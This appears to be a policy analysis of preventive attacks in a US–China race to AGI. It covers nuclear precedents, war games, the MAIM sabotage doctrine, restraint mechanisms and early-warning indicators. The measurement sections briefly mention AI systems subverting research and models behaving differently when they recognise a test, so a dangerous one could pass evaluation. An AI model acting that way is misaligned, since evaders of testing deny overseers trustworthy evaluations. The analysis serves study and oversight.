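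RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards AGI") argues that not knowing what AGI can do might put especially strong pressure on leaders to act, but might also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. Under the inequality above, doubt about the shift makes an attack harder to justify, because it raises the chance of success that an attack needs. This holds only if leaders compare risks in this way. A president who refuses to tolerate even a 10% chance of domination might still attack.

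### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because governments repeatedly had to decide whether to attack before a rival became stronger. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Year | Government considering attack | Target | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | United States | China's nuclear programme | Did not attack | China tested a bomb that October |
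| 1969 | Soviet Union | China's nuclear sites | Sounded out Washington, did not attack | Border talks began |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Bombed it | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's Yongbyon complex | Prepared strike options, then made a deal | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 2003 | United States and allies | Iraq's suspected weapons programmes | Invaded | Inspectors found no active nuclear programme |
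| 2007 | Israel | A reactor in Syria | Bombed it | Syria did not retaliate |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's nuclear sites | Bombed them | Iran and the United States were in conflict again by March 2026 |

The states that suffered these attacks had no nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union held back from attacking China, even though China had only a small, vulnerable arsenal. Washington's cool response and other considerations also influenced Moscow, so the case does not prove that a few warheads were enough to deter it. Still, no government has opened hostilities by bombing the weapons programme of a rival that already had nuclear weapons. A US attack on a Chinese AI programme, or a Chinese attack on a US one, would be much riskier than the raids on Iraq or Syria.

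The American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in 1964 is perhaps the most instructive case. The United States was far stronger than China, knew roughly where the main facilities were and had raised the idea of joint action with Moscow. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and President Johnson's senior advisers preferred to let China test rather than attack without provocation. In the model's terms, they thought the shift in power would be small. An official who believed Chinese superintelligence would make the United States defenceless would expect a much larger shift.

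The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme within a single decade, and this history may affect how China's leaders interpret American discussion of strikes on data centres.

The success of an attack is also hard to judge. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq put more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which outsiders fully uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. As in Iraq, an attack on an AI programme could drive the work underground and convince doubters in the target's government that the technology was worth having.

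The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that the belief q can be wrong. American leaders were confident that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, and Iraq's earlier deception made its denials hard to believe. Foreign governments would find a secret AI project at least as difficult to assess, because software leaves fewer traces than a reactor.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compared attacks on nuclear programmes that states carried out or considered between 1941 and 2000. They found in 2010 that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic and when the two countries' interests diverged. This fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on expected conflict. But there are few known cases, and governments may still be hiding others. The record is more useful for identifying what held leaders back than for estimating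 a rate of attack that could apply to AI.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that a nuclear power may risk nuclear war to avoid a dangerous shift. President Kennedy's advisers proposed bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. The crisis ended in a bargain that included the secret withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. With the invented numbers above, a 3% chance of nuclear war would have been enough to rule out an attack. Kennedy knowingly ran a much greater risk, although he rejected the most dangerous option.

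### What players do in war games

War games let researchers study choices that governments have never had to make. The best evidence on fear comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), for which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether each team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system, and whether it knew of a similar weakness in its own.

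Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear did lead some teams to hand launch authority to subordinates or automate it, which could cause trouble later in a crisis.

According to Schneider, overconfidence and anger are more common causes of first strikes than fear. The model can account for overconfidence but not anger. Leaders who think the shift is as likely as not need a 57% chance of success to justify attacking, so if the true chance is 40% but their generals promise 70%, they will attack when they should wait. AI could make this worse by producing detailed, persuasive plans that nobody can test. A government that believed a foreign AI agent had killed its citizens might attack in anger, without any calculation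 about next year's balance of power.

These games are more informative about preemptive attack than about preventive attack. States decide on preventive attack more slowly, so anger has time to fade, but officials also have time to build a case for war.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published on 29 April 2026, describes Breakwater, a game RAND developed in which players compete over AI. The researchers want to know when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, either to secure its own lead or to keep the other side from reaching AGI first. They are also examining how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect the risks players take, and what stabilises the competition.

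RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they should not yet change anyone's estimate very much. The game's design could, however, help test Burdette and Demelash's argument about beliefs. Researchers could give several pairs of teams the same intelligence and tell only some of them that the first state to reach AGI would keep its lead for good. If those teams attacked more often, belief in a lasting lead would be a plausible cause.

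Even a well-designed game needs many repetitions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that most games described as analytic have not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for errors and bias, or included enough control runs. If three of ten plays ended in an attack, the usual 95% confidence interval for the probability of attack would run from about 7% to 65%. That estimate would also describe how players behave when they know that nobody will die. The discussions before an attack may be more valuable than the number of attacks, because they can reveal an option or a misunderstanding that planners had missed.

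### Making the estimate

An analyst can combine this evidence more safely by splitting the forecast into conditional steps. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this method to the argument behind MAIM. It separates the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence from the claim that China would attack if it expected that loss.

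Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Chinese leaders will come to expect such a loss at 30%, and the chance that they would then attack at 10%. If nothing else would make them attack, the overall estimate is 3%. Reliable evidence that they expected such a loss would raise it to 10%, which is alarming but far from certain. Giving separate figures also helps colleagues see where they disagree. Those who doubt that Beijing believes in superintelligence will dispute the 30%, and the 10% will be disputed by anyone impressed by the restraint of 1969.

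Analysts need a separate estimate for each government and each kind of attack. Covert sabotage is much more likely than bombing, because leaders can deny it and may think they can limit it. An average of the two would understate the need to prepare for sabotage and overstate the danger of an air raid.

Rendall and colleagues suggest two developments that should raise the estimated likelihood of an attack. One is clear evidence that a rival's leading AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, which would make it harder for leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The other is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If fighting had already begun there, sparing the other side's data centres would no longer prevent a war, and the remaining restraint would be fear of making it worse. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026 as part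 of a conflict already under way.

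## Making attacks on AI programmes less attractive

A government that fears a preventive attack on its AI programme can make the attack more likely to fail, make the consequences worse for the attacker, or make peace more attractive. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls these strategies protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. He defines preventive attack broadly, including missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats. The targets range from chip factories and power lines to researchers and investors, so no single measure could guard against every kind of attack.

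### Protecting the programme

A state can intercept attacks, hide its sites, harden them, or spread the work so widely that losing one site matters little. It could place some of the spare capacity in allied countries. Hardening differs from target to target. Thick concrete may stop a missile, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password or a bribed engineer.

These measures need no threats or promises, because they are in place before the rival decides whether to attack. The state must therefore spend money and accept slower work in advance. The more a government values reaching AGI first, the more it will resent the delay. In the United States, private firms own most of the industry and can resist sacrifices they think unnecessary. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores how even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive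 edge. That would give firms a commercial reason to accept the sacrifices, but the argument rests on scenarios rather than measurements.

Partial protection may help little, since an attacker can target whatever the defender left exposed. Mueller adds that protection deters only if attacking costs something. Suppose, for illustration, that a cyberattack costs $5 million and has a 1% chance of stopping a programme, and that stopping it is worth $10 billion to the attacker. The attack would almost certainly fail, but its expected value would be $100 million, twenty times its cost.

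A backup power supply is unlikely to make a rival feel threatened, and Mueller thinks most protective measures add little offensive power. Concealment is riskier, because it can look like the start of a secret programme. Mueller's "preempt" option, destroying the rival's means of attack first, would confirm the rival's worst fears and could start a major war.

### Threatening to retaliate

Retaliation looks cheaper, at least for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to attack the attacker's own AI programme may not deter a state that is behind in AI. If Beijing expected to stay behind, it might accept the loss of its own data centres in order to destroy America's. The threat would have to involve greater harm, and the greater the harm, the more a rival may doubt that Washington would risk inflicting it.

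Nuclear weapons help deter large attacks on AI programmes, but nobody would expect a nuclear response to a spoiled training run, and neither side knows exactly which attacks would provoke one. A government can make a lesser threat believable by staking its reputation on a public promise to carry it out. It can also put data centres near towns, so that a strike would be more likely to escalate, though residents might object to being put at risk.

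A red line, a stated limit backed by a threat of retaliation, also adds credibility. But a precise red line lets a rival work out how far it can safely go, and leaders dislike limiting their own options. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

Threats of retaliation also depend on attribution, or working out who attacked. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a hacker or a hired saboteur might escape identification, and attackers who expect to stay hidden have little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller argues that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. There is also a danger of punishing a state for an accident or for somebody else's attack. Better forensic skills reduce both dangers without threatening anyone. Rivals find it harder to judge the intent behind forces built for retaliation,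 because those forces could also strike first.

### Reassuring the rival

Japan's leaders went to war with the much stronger United States in 1941 because they found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way. Washington could make not attacking more acceptable to them by allowing American and Chinese firms to develop AI jointly, by being more open about its programme, or even by leaving its own AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack.

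All of these measures have drawbacks. Sharing technology strengthens the rival, and openness makes targets easier for it to find. Deliberate vulnerability would be difficult to arrange in an industry as large and scattered as America's. A suspicious government may also see an offer as a trick to gain time, or as a sign of weakness to exploit. Reputations change slowly, and foreign observers will usually believe a state's actions over its words when the two conflict.

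Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. If Chinese and American hospitals relied on a shared medical AI service, each government would have a continuing reason for restraint, because it could lose the service. A one-off gift of technology would give the recipient no such reason once the technology had arrived.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Protecting an AI programme conflicts with reassuring rivals, because a state cannot make its programme both as safe and as vulnerable as possible. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy that relies on vulnerability.

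Some analysts argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome even nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Both risks would give them reason to stop the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the argument and identify the most dangerous route as "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and rivals could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone adopts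 MAIM as a doctrine, so they should agree on how to limit sabotage.

The escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert operations that spoil training runs. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or nearby power plants. At the top, a state might threaten assets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to show growing alarm and give the other side a chance to stop.

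This arrangement is supposed to stay stable if states explain the escalation ladder in advance, link sabotage to specific national interests and keep discussing their red lines. They would also have to avoid hardening their projects so heavily that it looked like a drastic escalation, and gradually add transparency and verification.

For those who favour MAIM, Oscar Delaney, in an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. This is the opposite of siting them near civilians to make retaliation more credible. He also suggests forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor AI projects and, if necessary, interfere with them. But criminals or North Korean hackers could also use any opening a laboratory left for Beijing.

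### The objections to MAIM, and its authors' replies

RAND's critics of MAIM object first that it gives leaders no obvious moment to attack. Delaney points out that automated research can increase gradually, and that a leading state could add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. David Abecassis thinks recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act.

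Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that a huge number of AI systems designing their own successors would clearly justify disruption. They add that vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone can see when a power grid fails, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems are doing.

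That makes poor intelligence a more serious problem than a vague threshold. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that knowledge of a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He repeats an earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

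Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the source, but a doctrine under which officials prepare sabotage and act on signs of recursion could still make a false alarm more dangerous.

The RAND critics also say that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That limit matters if the attacker wants to destroy an entire industry, but corrupting one training run might take only a single insider. Delaney counts an attack campaign as successful if it delays American development by six months. A delay of that length might justify a cheap cyberattack but hardly a war, since a state would need a longer delay to make fighting worthwhile.

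Another objection is that a threatened state loses its programme whether it gives up its bid for superintelligence or continues and is sabotaged by a rival, but continuing at least gives it a chance of success. It may therefore prefer to continue, and to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first could let it block the attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that even the prospect of mutual destruction won't deter leaders who regard losing their sovereignty as worse.

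Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend money on protection and might steer it away from recursion towards less dangerous methods. If it pressed on, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

The threats must also be believable. Delaney notes that physical attacks on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, and that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Escalating gradually could demonstrate resolve without going straight to bombing.

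Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a state no matter who carries it out. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early escalation can itself communicate a red line. Engineers might blame a ruined training run on faulty software and see no message in it, or blame the wrong country and misread whose red line they crossed. A state that wants its sabotage to communicate something has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and risk retaliation.

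Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American programme by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, and the chance that China attacks successfully but Washington does not back down is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even on these fairly favourable estimates, the outcome that MAIM's supporters want is only about one and a half times as likely as a dangerous confrontation. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and the attack could be no more than a series of cyberattacks.

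In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable system that they could verify. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and reject the demand that it meet every condition of nuclear deterrence. This makes the proposal more defensible but also more dependent on inspections that rivals have yet to accept. Mazarr, writing after the reply, still considered the threat of attack impractical and destabilising.

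### Riding out the transition

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines formal pledges not to attack the other side's AI development with better intelligence, continued investment and a more resilient society. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. He says most reports agree that Chinese experts also see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If Beijing came to expect a sudden loss, his strategy would be much harder to make work.

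A related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing, AI-enabled military capabilities. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so leaders had less reason to fire in haste.

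Under AGI Rideout, a government might spend its next billion dollars on a backup site, spare electrical equipment and defences against drone swarms. These would be useful whether AGI arrived in two years or twenty, and whichever country reached it first. A government bent on racing would instead buy a larger training cluster, while one bent on slowing down would try to limit the size of everyone's clusters. The aim of AGI Rideout is to avoid disaster along the way and keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI.

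Washington could start AGI Rideout without China's consent, which is a large practical advantage over any agreed limit. But the strategy does not change the pace of development, so it cannot by itself stop companies from building a system they fail to control. China might also find some of the new countermeasures threatening. An AI system that finds and disables hostile drones could also help American forces attack, whatever its designers intended.

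### Showing restraint

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such a threat "trampling" and examines how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not do this. The paper sees restraint as self-interested, because a preventive war by a rival would hurt the United States even if it won.

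The obstacle is the commitment problem, meaning that a government cannot easily assure its rivals that it will keep its promises once it is dominant. Breaking its word would do it serious harm now, but might matter much less once it no longer needed trading partners or allies. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the current ones were tempted to exploit their dominance. China has promised since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and many American strategists still do not rely on that promise. A promise about powers that nobody has yet held would be even harder to trust.

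Patell and Guest use a simple game to show which signals could work. Suppose dominance would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government. If the government spends 50 on a gesture of goodwill, it can still wait until it is dominant and then attack, because the money is gone either way. Restraint is worthwhile only if the government would face a penalty of at least 1,000 for breaking its promise not to attack. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty, especially if voters benefit from the betrayal.

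Some of Patell and Guest's proposals need no new technology. American officials could meet their Chinese counterparts regularly to keep assurances current when leaders or aims change. Washington could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write that principle into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Companies matter here as well as governments. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

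Congress could also demand more control over first strikes, covert action and the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. It would have to draft such laws carefully. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might not meet that definition, because it could take minutes and put no soldiers in the field. Tighter rules could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced special safeguards for AI-derived weapons, foreign governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

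The more speculative measures would create penalties or physical limits that do not depend on goodwill:

- Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it did not control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- An active shield would be a weapon able to fire only in response to an attack.
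- Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike.

These mechanisms could make a promise much more credible, but each has serious weaknesses. A dominant United States might retake the chips by force, or build new weapons without the restrictions. A rival might fool an active shield into staying locked during a real attack, or set off the degradation system with false evidence. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to such limits on its sovereignty today.

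Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival would also be uncertain whether a decisive strategic advantage was possible and who would get it. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that Washington would then crush them. The combined risk would be 15%. If they considered that outcome ten times as bad as a preventive war that was certain to avert it, they would attack at any risk above 10%. Reassurance that lowered the 60% to 30% would cut the combined risk to 7.5%, and they would not attack.

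Hendrycks and Khoja simply assume that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They are probably right that no promise would satisfy a government certain of both the danger and its rival's intent, but few governments will be certain of either.

### Comparing the options

The options differ most in how soon they would take effect and how well they would work in a crisis. The ratings are approximate, and those for MAIM depend heavily on how far up the escalation ladder a state has moved.

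| Option | Speed | Cost | Credibility | Danger in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and redundancy | Months to years | High, mostly in advance | High if rivals can see some of it | Low, higher if sites are secret |
| Threat of retaliation | Immediate with existing forces | Low unless carried out | High against bombing, low against covert sabotage | High, especially if attribution is wrong |
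| Transparency and shared benefits | Months to years | Some loss of secrecy and lead | Low at first, grows with good conduct | Low, though openness can help an attacker |
| MAIM | Sabotage soon, an agreed ladder much later | Low for hacking, enormous if it leads to war | Moderate for cyberattacks, low for bombing | Very high |
| AGI Rideout | Years | High | Fairly high, needs little trust | Low to moderate |
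| Legal and diplomatic restraint | Months to years | Low to moderate | Modest, most useful when rivals are uncertain | Low |
| Escrow, active shields, automatic degradation | Many years | Very high | Potentially high | Moderate, because false signals could disarm the owner |

Backups and better attribution are the best first steps, because they require no trust between rivals and look least like preparations for an attack. Legal and diplomatic restraint takes few resources by comparison and can proceed at the same time.

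## Building an early-warning system

Backup sites and better attribution take months or years to put in place, and governments will fund them sooner if they have warning of a crisis. To build an early-warning system, a government specifies the event it fears, chooses indicators and thresholds, assigns people to collect the evidence, decides whom to tell, and prepares an action for each alert level.

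### Turning a fear into something analysts can watch

"China gets AGI" would be a poor event to forecast, because nobody could agree on whether it had happened. Small changes in wording also produce very different forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated when AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person, and when it would fully automate labour. The median answers were more than 69 years apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends narrower milestones, such as AI's ability to work alone on long tasks.

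A more usable version would be that AI systems will start doing most of the research at a leading Chinese developer, with little human direction, within three months. Officials in Beijing could write the same sentence about an American company, and would have more reason to, since American models are ahead. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that China is mainly pursuing wide use of AI. If so, an American warning system designed only to detect a secret AGI project could miss the change that matters most.

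Cynthia Grabo, a career US warning analyst, set out a method for choosing indicators in a handbook she wrote in the early 1970s. While things are calm, analysts list what a rival would have to do before the feared event, based on logic, the rival's doctrine and its past behaviour. For AI there is almost no past behaviour, so analysts have to rely mainly on logic. For example, a developer that was automating its research would probably move chips from serving paying customers to internal work, and might hire fewer junior researchers.

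*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track such a change and suggests who should collect each figure. Companies can record how researchers spend their time, what their AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems subvert the research process. Governments can collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources.

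China will not give the United States records of how its companies' employees spend their time, so American analysts would have to rely on outside estimates and espionage to monitor Chinese laboratories. Reporting by American companies would still help, because analysts who knew how hiring, publishing and chip use had changed at an American company as it automated its research would have a better idea of what to look for in China.

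Setting thresholds is harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on research automation, but neither has said at what value it would slow down. For some indicators, past data can help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a gap of two months would be new and worth an alert.

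Some obvious thresholds would trigger alerts constantly. No model since GPT-4 has held first place on Epoch's index for much more than three months, so people would soon lose interest in alerts for every new top model. Fixed thresholds for computing power also become outdated quickly. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. At that pace, developers would exceed ten times the computing power of today's largest training run within 15 to 20 months, without any dramatic change in their plans.

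### Six indicators and their latest readings

Chips and data centres are hard to hide and slow to build, which makes them good for long-range warning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, compares Huawei's next AI chip with Nvidia's and finds that Nvidia's does about 25 times as many low-precision operations a second. China could partly make up for that by using more chips or by renting foreign data centres, though Washington has recently made renting more difficult.

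Sudden secrecy gives less warning, and it may only mean that a company is protecting its trade secrets. A lack of alarming news is not very reassuring either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries would try to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage, and that US defence laboratories lacked the capacity to avoid being surprised by one.

The most useful recent evidence on military adoption comes from a CNAS study that the Chinese website Huxiu republished in translation. *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) ("US report says China's advanced AI systems threaten US national security") reports that leading Chinese models are good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and delays have kept the armed forces from deploying them widely.

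| Indicator | Latest reading | Source | Lag | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and data centres | Nvidia's newest chip about 25 times as fast as Huawei's next one | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Months | Rented or smuggled chips; plentiful electricity without chips to use it |
| Capability tests | Best US model 65, best Chinese model 47 on the Artificial Analysis index | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Days after release, months after training | Leaked test questions; models that hide abilities; a changed index |
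| Share of AI research done by AI | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic, for August 2026 | Weeks | The company defines the term and rates itself |
| Gap between internal and released models | No regular public figure | Developers' confidential reports, if governments require them | Unknown | Companies may delay a release for safety or commercial reasons |
| Sudden secrecy | Companies withheld details of encryption discoveries | US and company statements, December 2026 | Days to months | Trade secrets; responsible handling of a security flaw |
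| Military adoption | Chinese models useful for planning but not widely deployed | CNAS, through Huxiu, September 2026 | Months to years | Ambitious plans and demonstrations that never reach the troops |

No single indicator could support a serious decision, but Chan and colleagues expect combinations to be more revealing. For example, if AI took over more high-stakes research decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, people would probably be losing control of the research process.

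### How far China is behind

Published estimates of the US–China gap look contradictory. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and the Chinese outlet Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government testing body, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, and the CNAS study gives a range of three to 12 months.

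The gap between American and Chinese models can be measured in test scores or in time. Suppose the best American model scores 92 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 89.5, which an American model first reached eight months earlier. The Chinese score is 2.7% lower, and China is eight months behind. As both countries approach full marks, the percentage shrinks even if the delay does not. The delay is more useful for early warning because it gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last.

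The measured delay between American and Chinese models depends partly on when companies release them. If American companies hold a finished model back for four months and Chinese companies for one, a seven-month gap between public models means a ten-month gap between the laboratories. If American companies then started releasing models sooner, China would appear to fall further behind even though nothing had changed in either country's laboratories.

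Rankings can change because newer models come out or because an index changes its method. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, because newer models had overtaken it. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 28% below the best American one on the same index. Part of the drop came from a recent change in the index's method, which added some tests on which Chinese models did worse.

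Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese laboratories have less access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. This is a plausible trade-press estimate rather than a measurement. The gap also varies by field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind American models at offensive cyber tasks in a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. For an analyst worried about power grids, that result matters more than the overall score.

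The evidence that China is behind has done little to calm Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this partly to misleading indicators. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI developers are short of advanced chips, not power. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian argues that people who already fear losing tend to pick out evidence that confirms the fear. A warning team could guard against this by deciding what result would make it less worried, and writing that down, before it looks at a new figure.

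### Where the measurements break down

Capability tests are least reliable for the most advanced models, the ones an early-warning system most needs to track. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a human professional an hour. The horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR estimates a model's horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few long ones and can vary widely.

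In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. An official whose alert threshold fell between the lowest and highest figures could have justified either issuing an alert or not issuing one. METR deserves credit for publishing all three, since a single number would have misled more people.

Older tests fail in less obvious ways. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024, close to the expert level of about 90%. After that, even a large improvement in ability could add only a few points. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers train for whichever tests attract attention. CAISI reduced the leakage problem in its DeepSeek evaluation by including two sets of questions that developers had not seen.

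Companies' own figures are closer to the feared event but harder to check. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company might overstate such a figure to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation. An outside auditor could catch gross errors cheaply by rerating a random sample of the work.

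Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a dangerous model might pass. The Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring this tendency directly but cautions that the methods are immature. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, but they cannot easily prove that the model did not recognise them.

Extrapolating a trend avoids some of these difficulties but assumes that the trend will continue. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Extrapolation is bad at catching breaks of this kind, which is largely what a warning system is for.

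### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose the feared event has a 2% chance in any quarter. The system issues an alert in 80% of quarters when the event happens and in 10% of quarters when it does not. That sounds like a fairly good system.

In 1,000 quarters, the event would happen in 20, and the system would catch 16 of them. It would also sound 98 false alerts in the 980 quiet quarters. The probability that an alert is true is therefore

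16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

and there are about six false alerts for each true one. The system misses four of the 20 events. Silence is informative too: it lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.5%, provided the rival is not hiding the signs.

A second alert from an independent indicator of the same quality raises the probability that the first alert is true to 57%. The second indicator would confirm about 13 of the 16 true alerts and about ten of the 98 false ones.

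Independent indicators are hard to obtain, and analysts can easily mistake related ones for them. Two agencies may hear the same rumour from the same engineer, or two test scores may rise because the same questions leaked. If the second indicator repeats 50% of the first's false alarms and confirms 90% of its true alerts, the probability that an alert is true when both indicators give it is only 23%, up from 14% after the first alone. If the second merely copies the first, the probability stays at 14%.

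The difference could determine whether a government attacks. In the earlier bargaining example, a preventive attack was never worthwhile for leaders who put the chance of a real shift in power below about 26%. Their estimate stays below that threshold after either one alert or the two correlated alerts. If their advisers treat the correlated alerts as independent, the leaders will put the chance at 57% and may decide that an attack is worthwhile.

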